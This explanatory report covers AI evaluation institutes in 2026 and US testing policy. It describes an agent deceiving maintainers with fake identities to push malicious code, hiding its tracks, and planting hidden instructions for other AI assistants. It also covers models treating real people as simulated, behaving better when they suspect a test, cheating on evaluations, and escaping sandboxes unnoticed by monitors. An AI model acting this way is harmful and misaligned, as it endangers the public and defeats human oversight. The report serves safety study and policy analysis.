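In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that others will install. It chose an open-source project on GitHub and researched the maintainers, the people who approve changes. It then submitted malicious code and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

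Agents also sent real people messages and files, some with harmful contents, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the malicious code only in an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so the ten runs were not independent.

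Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and caught them only because its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

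The institute told GitHub, helped it remove what the agents had left behind, and published its report a week later. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and revised how it designs them, and was resuming most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. They also do more to check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

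### Why the test itself was hazardous

Switching off safeguards and providing internet access both make a test more like a real attack, but each also removes a barrier. With safeguards on, classifiers might have blocked some of the agent's work on malicious code. On a closed network, the agent would have had no real people to deceive.

With both barriers gone, little except the model's training protected the public from the agents. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its staff had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

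A mistake in the task's instructions added to the danger, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the permitted scope. UK AISI describes a similar case in another cyber test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the July incident, though, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

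Developers have had the same problem in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber tests with safeguards off. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error had given them access. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July.

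Cutting off the internet completely would make tests safer but less informative, since an agent might fail only because it could not download a common tool. The institute is instead building more precise controls into its cyber ranges. These could, for example, let an agent download software but stop it from creating accounts or posting messages. The controls have to work even when a capable agent looks for ways around them.

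### Did the model know that its targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the test's design would be mainly at fault. The institute and Anthropic investigated this separately while sharing their findings. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. The institute usually depends on material from developers, but here it held the records that Anthropic needed. It also shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

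Järviniemi and colleagues tested how Mythos 5 would respond to stronger evidence that its target was real. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

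After about four additions, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tried also attacked in situations where the models answered, if asked, that an attack would harm real people.

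Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

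This kind of reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept the claim that a target is simulated. Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar case for this reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out whether only one model behaved this way. In each challenge, the agent had already failed several times and could attack someone outside the exercise.

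| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
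| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It may behave differently on a network it takes to be real.

### When a model suspects a test

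Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in these simulations, possibly because of better training. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

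The problem has since grown. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 30% of runs when it detects no signs of a test, and never when it does detect them. If it detects such signs in 96% of test runs, testers will see it break the rules in only 1.2% of them. Users whose tasks don't look like tests would face the full 30% rate, which is 25 times higher.

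The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. Anthropic has a narrower measure, which uses the model's internal activity to look for cases where treating the situation as a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much.

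A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

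Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent might attack people it thinks are simulated when it would leave real people alone. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such attacks seriously, because in July Mythos 5 claimed that real people were simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, since the model may be responding to the test.

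Testers could discard every run in which the model voices a suspicion, but at a rate of 96% they would have almost nothing left. They would also miss any suspicions the model doesn't write down. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes studies of an earlier Mythos model's internal activity, which showed that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. According to the same post, Apollo Research, an outside tester, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

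Written reasoning is becoming less informative in other ways too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

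The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

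This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that suspects it is being tested might deliberately do badly, but it can't complete a 32-step attack without the skill to do so. The cyber results are therefore still good evidence of a model's minimum ability. The institute has much weaker evidence of how a model will behave once people are using it.

### The dispute over who tests first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, although it had given US testers access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times, described this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's reasons were unclear, and UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.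 The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

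A senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The policy does not necessarily conflict with the UK's test of GPT-6 Astra, because US agencies may have examined that model first. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

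This makes some sense, because a model that can attack a network may find unknown flaws in government systems, and the US would want to fix those in its own before anyone else could look for them. Each additional organisation that holds a reduced-safeguard model also adds to the risk of a leak or an accident.

But the UK's systems face the same attacks, and the Cabinet Office argued that no country can deal with the risks alone. A second team may also find problems that the first one missed. The UK could still test a model between the US review and the model's release, but the institute has no time to do so if the company releases the model as soon as US agencies have finished.

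On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the length of the interruption at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

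The institute then received an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off and tested it before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. It has also tested a newer model under the code name DERWENT, whose developer it has not disclosed. The institute had eventually gained access to Mythos 5.1 too. The simulations that Järviniemi and colleagues published in October included that model, with its cyber classifiers off and its full reasoning visible. But this access came too late for the institute to find problems that Anthropic could have fixed before customers used the model.

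Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should depend on it less. They want it to support British companies that test AI, for example by helping to set the requirements for government contracts, and to do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. This would give the institute useful work if early access were interrupted again, but it would not replace the tests, because a British company would need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model too.

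A UK law that made testing a condition of sale might not secure early access either, because a developer could release its model later in Britain than elsewhere. If the White House repeated its request, an American company would also have to choose between following its own government's wishes and entering the British market early.

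## The US testing centre and its agreements with five developers

The US centre, part of NIST, tests many of the same models as the UK institute under similar voluntary agreements, but it has far less money, and in 2026 the White House took closer control of it. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

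### From two agreements to five

The centre began under President Biden and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Its survival was uncertain after President Trump took office. He cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

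The administration kept the centre but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks, including security research, tests for national security and analysis of foreign competitors.

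On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

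The outline of the terms is public. Besides borrowing models with reduced safeguards, the centre may test models before and after release, work in classified settings and do joint research with the developers. The companies receive the findings and decide whether to change their products.

The agreements are not public. NIST has not said how early a developer must hand over a model, whether testers may examine its weights or internal records, or who may publish the results. It also has not explained what changed in the renegotiation. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason.

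### The TRAINS Taskforce

Other agencies have much of the knowledge needed to judge dangerous answers, so the centre convenes experts from several of them in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Evaluators from across government may join the centre's tests, and they give regular feedback through the taskforce.

This also spares each agency from negotiating its own access to every model. A developer can deal with one office in the Commerce Department and still have its model examined by people who work on weapons or intelligence.

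The centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name. Other agencies presumably lead most of the classified work. In June 2026 an executive order required several of them, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.

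### Meta's absence

Meta did not join in May. By late June it was the only major US developer without an agreement, and its policy staff were still negotiating with the Commerce Department (Kuo, 2026, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*). Meta said it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

No such agreement with Meta appears to have been announced by early December. In September, Meta signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but signing it does not give the centre access to Meta's models. The commitment concerns independent audits and companies' internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

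### What the tests have found

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The public has seen only a handful of the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that the centre had found security flaws in their systems, which the companies then fixed.

There is less public evidence of this kind from 2026. Transformer noted that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The US centre may still have reported flaws that the companies chose not to publish.

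The centre's most detailed public work concerns Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, so the centre can run them on its own servers without asking permission. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

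In a later evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The table gives some of the centre's scores, as percentages except in the last row.

| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
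| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, but a few outside parties may have seen it | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method designed for school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d* on the centre's scale, the model's chance of solving the task is

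1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

DeepSeek's model scored close to the leading American models on several public tests but far behind them on the two hidden ones. The hidden tests may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from very strong ones. Another possible explanation is that developers train on public tests or tune their models to them. But the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped just as sharply between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, and DeepSeek's model also trailed badly on the public hacking challenges.

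The estimate of eight months also depends on the choice of tests. The centre gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. It had committed to the tests in advance, which kept it from choosing them to make DeepSeek look bad.

One of the centre's official duties is to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so readers have reason to look for bias in these comparisons. But the centre reported that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost less to run on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and ability.

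### GLM-5.2 and the use of reduced safeguards

In July 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and in hacking ability it matched Opus 4.6, about four months older.

In a test called ExploitBench, models received known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and tried to build working attacks. Points depended on how powerful the attacks were. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

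The centre disabled the filters around the three American models so that blocked requests would not lower their scores, but it did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse. Its agreements with American developers therefore also make its measurements of Chinese models more useful, since an estimate of how many months those models are behind the frontier means little unless the frontier is measured properly.

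The centre tested safeguards on the publicly available versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack when the centre didn't state a malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a user describes a task than to what the task involves. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

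GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that the centre tried took control of it. When the centre used an automated search to find new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but easier than the closed American ones. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove its refusals, so it is at least as easy to misuse as these results show.

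### Cheating agents and a chemistry benchmark

Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, whereas refusals make it look weaker. The centre's research blog discusses cheating in an article called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent cheats when it earns the score without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In a hacking challenge, for example, it might search the internet for a published solution. Testers who look only at the score will credit it with an ability it may not have, and a model that cheats often will rank above a more skilled one that doesn't.

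For chemistry, the centre worked with Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI. The two signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025, and Scale published the first benchmark from it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose the subject.

The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or bad purposes, whereas earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale wanted to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone.

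Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. A high score means a model is useful for this kind of chemistry, which benefits chemists doing legitimate work.

The results on judgement are more worrying. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts' ratings, and the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Answering is sometimes appropriate, because many such questions have ordinary uses. But Scale expected the models to answer more readily when the benefit was high and the risk low, and found no such relationship.

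Scale has kept the data private, although testing a closed model on it normally means trusting the developer not to keep the questions.

The centre continues to write guidance on such measurements. NIST lists a draft on evaluating AI-driven uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement.

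### Closer control by the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department did not explain the departure, but Axios' sources said Fall had resigned (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director and still held both roles in November.

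Between these two departures, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order on AI, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as part of a wider fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

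A reasonable argument for keeping some results secret is that a report that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of system might help an attacker before anyone has fixed the weakness. That risk would justify withholding details or delaying a report, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold findings about how well a released model's safeguards work.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, members of Congress were still asking about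 the halt in August, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its duties did not noticeably change.

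In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

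By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department. Later that month the administration chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton is also responsible for AI policy. If the October plan still holds, some of the government's AI testers will report partly to the director of national intelligence.

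Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre's experience in June, when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models, gives the second view some support. The centre had apparently tested the models a few days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which a small group of senior officials and business leaders fought over. Officials might at least listen to a centre that reports directly to the White House. But while its reviews remain unpublished, nobody outside government can tell whether officials have changed or ignored them, so this arrangement would reduce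 public trust in the results even if it gave the centre more influence.

### What the publication halt covers

The centre kept publishing some research after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had stopped is too broad. The centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the instruction, and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, the centre and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). The centre's list of publications also includes a report on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August, and the guidance on incidents and uplift.

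All the model assessments published since June are of Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that the halt applies only to reviews of American models, or of models that developers share under the agreements. Officials may instead have approved the Chinese assessments one by one. The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

The halt may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. The latest full evaluation of an American model on the centre's list is a joint pre-release test with Britain from before the centre was renamed in 2025, so it had stopped publishing such reports in full well before June 2026. Some results for American models still appear as points of comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

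Readers can learn from the US government how easily a Chinese model helps with an attack and how some American models compare, but not what the centre told an American developer before a release or whether the developer fixed any problems the centre found.

### Budget and legislation

Press reports give two figures for the centre's budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, with the UK institute receiving almost six times as much. The higher figure includes the $10 million that Congress provides each year and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

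The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also uses the $15 million figure. It estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year, about what Britain already spends, to carry out all its AI-readiness tasks under the Action Plan.

No law sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change or abolish them. Members of Congress have worked on two bills that would give it a legal basis:

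- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in late June 2026. Some members wanted to authorise more money, but a House rule prevented them from going above that ceiling.
- The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. It would also have the centre license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations. As of July its sponsors had released only a discussion draft. Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state laws.

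Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The first bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but developers could still refuse to hand over a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the extra money the centre could do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". He expects Congress to take a stronger interest only after something frightening happens.

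## Executive Order 14409: a classified benchmark and a 30-day review

The US centre leads unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate review of models' cyber abilities, led mainly by security agencies and largely hidden from the public. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The government is meant to examine such models first. Selected organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, would then use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything similar.

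### The text of the order

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, while CISA helps defend civilian networks.

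A model that passes the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department only consults on the design, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the assessments may build on the US centre's existing evaluations.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The government must protect the company's secrets through rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, disclosure and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or leaks the model). But the order creates no rights enforceable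 in court, so a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on other law or on a contract.

The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

Section 2 creates a cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to help repair the flaws that such models find. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate their searches for software flaws. It is meant to prevent conflicting scans, confirm that flaws are real and decide which patches are most urgent. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

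The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners might overlook these organisations. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to partners such as big technology companies and banks, though it added another 150 organisations on the day of the order, according to Fortune (2026).

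### Changes from the May draft

The White House abandoned a planned signing in May and issued a revised order in June, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The best-known change is to the government's early-access period, which was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A 90-day review would have been hard to fit into current release schedules. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 69 days after Mythos 5.1. A 30-day review allows about 21 working days, close to the 20 considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice.

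The final text also ended several weeks of speculation in Washington about "an FDA for AI", which would approve models as the FDA approves medicines. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nonetheless builds what a mandatory system would need most, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

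### A hypothetical model's path through the review

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at hacking. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 May and to the public some weeks later. The table shows what outsiders know about each step.

| Step | What is public | What is secret or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether the model is covered | Developers may ask while a model is still under development | The threshold (classified) |
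| Agencies apply the benchmark | It measures cyber abilities | The tasks and the scoring (classified) |
| The NSA's director decides | Whom the director must consult | How the model compared with the threshold (classified) |
| The government examines the model | The 30-day maximum and the types of protection | The detailed terms of access (unpublished) |
| The developer and the government choose trusted partners | The partners should help secure critical infrastructure | The selection criteria (unpublished) |
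| The developer releases the model | The order requires no licence | What the agencies do if they still have concerns |

Developers can't determine on their own whether a model is covered, so the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies building models with significant cyber abilities to expect to have to ask the government. The government may not explain its answer in much detail, because it shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, adds that a developer has little chance of challenging the decision.

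The order also sets no deadline for the decision. If the developer asks on 1 April and the NSA takes three weeks to answer, only nine days remain for the review before 1 May. The developer must then accept a short review or postpone the release. To apply the benchmark, the agencies would presumably need some access to the model before the 30 days begin, but the order doesn't explain how they would get it.

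The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

### The framework of August 2026

An official told Axios that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

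On 4 August, White House staff went over the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026). The article calls it a draft, so officials may have changed it afterwards.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details, and that nobody outside it knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In this reply, the official claimed a right to withhold the framework without giving a reason.

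*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Small companies can't plan for rules they don't know, while their largest competitors helped edit them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question had become more pressing in September, when the White House asked companies to let US agencies test models before Britain.

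No company or agency appears to have named a model that has gone through the finished framework or that the NSA's director has designated as covered. The best-documented government reviews came before August. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The general release came 13 days later, on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, which it announced on 21 July.

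### Can a company refuse?

OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of review process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). OpenAI complied anyway, which is the main evidence for critics who think the review isn't voluntary in practice.

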